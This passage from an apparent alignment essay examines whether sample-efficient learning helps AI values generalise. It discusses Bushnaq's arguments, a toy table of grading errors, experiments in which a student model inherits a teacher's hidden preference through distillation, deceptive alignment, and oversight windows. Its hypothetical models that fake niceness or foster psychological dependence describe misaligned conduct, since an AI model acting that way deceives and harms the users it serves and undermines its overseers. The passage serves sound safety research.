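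*Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends more varied training data, including scenarios generated by a program. Some of the variation should be in details that ought not to matter, much as one might train a vision system on objects with different surface patterns. The post also raises a concern about questions that never come up in ordinary training. For example, a model that has learned to be helpful and harmless might one day infer that humans are a small fraction of the beings it could help, and its training would not have settled how it should respond. The post offers an argument rather than a test, but it is consistent with the in-context learning experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues, where variety strongly influenced what a model learned. Those experiments tracked methods of prediction, not goals. A direct test would vary the number and variety of examples separately,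 train every model to the same level of skill, and compare what the models pursue in new situations.

### Does sample efficiency help with values?

In 2026 this became an open dispute among alignment researchers. Leo Gao had complained online that many alignment proposals contain a step of "magic" generalization, where developers train a model on cases they can check and hope it behaves well in cases they can't. Someone asked whether humans have a special ingredient that lets them learn well from few examples, and whether alignment researchers should be looking for it. Bushnaq thought there probably is one, but that by default it improves capabilities and does little for values.

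*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (Bushnaq, 2026) gives the full argument, part of which is that general skill lowers almost any loss, so training produces skill even when developers get the details wrong. For example, someone who meant to train a model on weather data but accidentally loaded Spanish Wikipedia would still get a more capable model. Good values are a much narrower target. Human raters may reward agreeableness more than sincerity, and a model that cared about people might spend time wondering whether its ten-millionth calculus problem was worth doing, and so score worse than a model with stranger aims and fewer distractions.

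If that is right, the intended objective does not even fit the training data best, and more data could make matters worse. To compare the intended objective with one rival, we can simplify the formula from Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues by making the effect of the bias a fixed number:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{intended} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{rival} \mid \text{data})} = b + n\,d$$

Here b is the head start that the inductive bias gives the intended objective, n is the number of examples, and d is how much better the intended objective fits each example on average. The numbers are invented, and a positive result means the intended objective is ahead.

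| What the examples favour | b | d | After 1,000 examples | After 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intended objective | −10 | 0.001 | −9 | 90 |
| Neither | −10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| The rival, because of grading errors | 10 | −0.001 | 9 | −90 |

Stopping training early is a mistake in the first row and a good idea in the last. In the middle row only the bias matters, and a bias that added 20 to b would put the intended objective ahead permanently. Engineers know how to build in assumptions about images, but no one has a comparable method for building in what people value.

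Bushnaq also argues that after training, a capable model can correct false beliefs by checking them against the world, but by default nothing outside the model except its trainers will correct its goals. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that answers to problems with logarithms usually start with a 2. When it uses the rule to model a suspension bridge in a storm, the results are wrong, and a capable model will find the error and drop the rule. Now suppose flawed training has taught it to seem nice and to make people psychologically dependent on it. If it notices the second tendency, no failed calculation shows that the tendency is a mistake. Whether it tries to change depends on its existing goals, and it might just as readily decide to drop the niceness.

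Bushnaq considers one possible solution, a model that wants to have the values its trainers intended. Such a model would correct a flawed value much as it would correct a wrong logarithm. But the trainers would first have to instil that desire strongly enough to outweigh the model's other desires, which is the original problem. The argument rests on examples, not measurements, and is strongest for systems that act for long periods without supervision. When people keep checking and retraining a model, they provide some of the correction that reality does not.

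Another argument treats sample efficiency as the ability to generalize. A learner that can fill wide gaps between its examples should also be able to extrapolate further beyond them before it fails. On this view, AlphaZero is the extreme case, because it became superhuman at chess without any outside examples. But the rules of chess gave it unlimited correct feedback, which Bushnaq thinks is missing for values.

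Bushnaq's respondent in the original exchange conceded much of this. Language models probably learn a decent concept of human values just from predicting text, since the concept helps them model the people who wrote it. But that concept lacks a firm connection to what the model does, and current training tends to produce many special cases instead. A learner that needed fewer examples to make the connection would help, because people could put more care into each one.

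A learner that needs fewer examples lets a team check each one more carefully. With 1,000 hours for checking, a team can spend 36 seconds on each of 100,000 examples, or an hour on each of 1,000. It can use some of that hour to consider what a model might wrongly conclude from the example and to write another that rules this out. That would correct the grading errors in the last row of the table and add some of the missing blue doors.

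Inspecting the training data would not catch everything. Qureshi's summary of a 2026 interview with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans describes experiments in which a "teacher" model with a preference for some animal generated numbers and a "student" model trained on them. The student partly acquired the preference, though the numbers had nothing to do with animals. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model. Someone who spent an hour on each list of numbers would have found nothing wrong. Training a student on a teacher's outputs, known as distillation, is one way developers reduce training, so the finding applies directly to some efficient learners.

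Careful checking also requires that people can tell good behaviour from bad. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, they still can with current models, because they can understand the models' work by reviewing it directly, sometimes with a model's help when the record is long. The post is concerned with later models and with situations nobody can check, where developers need a model to behave well for the right reasons.

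On balance, the reply seems right about the part of training meant to shape values. Needing fewer examples is an advantage there, and developers can still use as many as before. One estimate in the wider discussion put the human feedback used in such training at thousands of hours and suggested that developers could afford more than a hundred times as much. Bushnaq seems right about the rest of training, where a better inductive bias speeds up the learning of skills without changing values.

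### Smaller models inside better systems

Developers can build an agent by writing a program that calls a language model many times, passes text between calls and connects the model to tools. Paul Christiano guesses that, for a fixed level of capability, the world is safer if such agents have better programs and smaller language models. This would lower the risk of deceptive alignment, make oversight easier, and reduce the advantage of training on final outcomes.

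The reasoning resembles the case for built-in search. Each call to a small model does a limited amount of hidden work, and the plan connecting the calls is in readable text. A model too weak to reason about its own training within a single call would have to do so in that text. This argument from efficiency is better than the one about training time because the design reduces what the network itself can do, not only how long it trains. The argument depends on the text being an accurate record of the plan, and on developers not using the better program to make a large model even more capable. If they also train the whole system on the outcomes of long tasks, they lose one of the advantages Christiano had in mind.

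### Less time to notice

Developers learn about a system's goals partly by watching weaker versions of it misbehave. Suppose a training run takes 100 days, and for ten of those days the model is capable enough to show a bad objective but too weak to do harm with it. The developers have those ten days to notice the problem. A learner 100 times as efficient would pass through the same stage in under two and a half hours. The developers could save copies during training and study them before continuing, but they would have to decide to do so before seeing anything wrong.

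In 2025 Byrnes worried about a larger version of this problem, in which a new kind of learner, far more efficient than today's, could arrive with little warning. The savings from replacing LSTMs with transformers suggest that such jumps are possible. If efficiency tripled every year, researchers could learn from a series of slightly stronger systems, but a sudden thousandfold improvement would leave them with one system whose goals they had never seen in a weaker form. It would also let many more developers train another.
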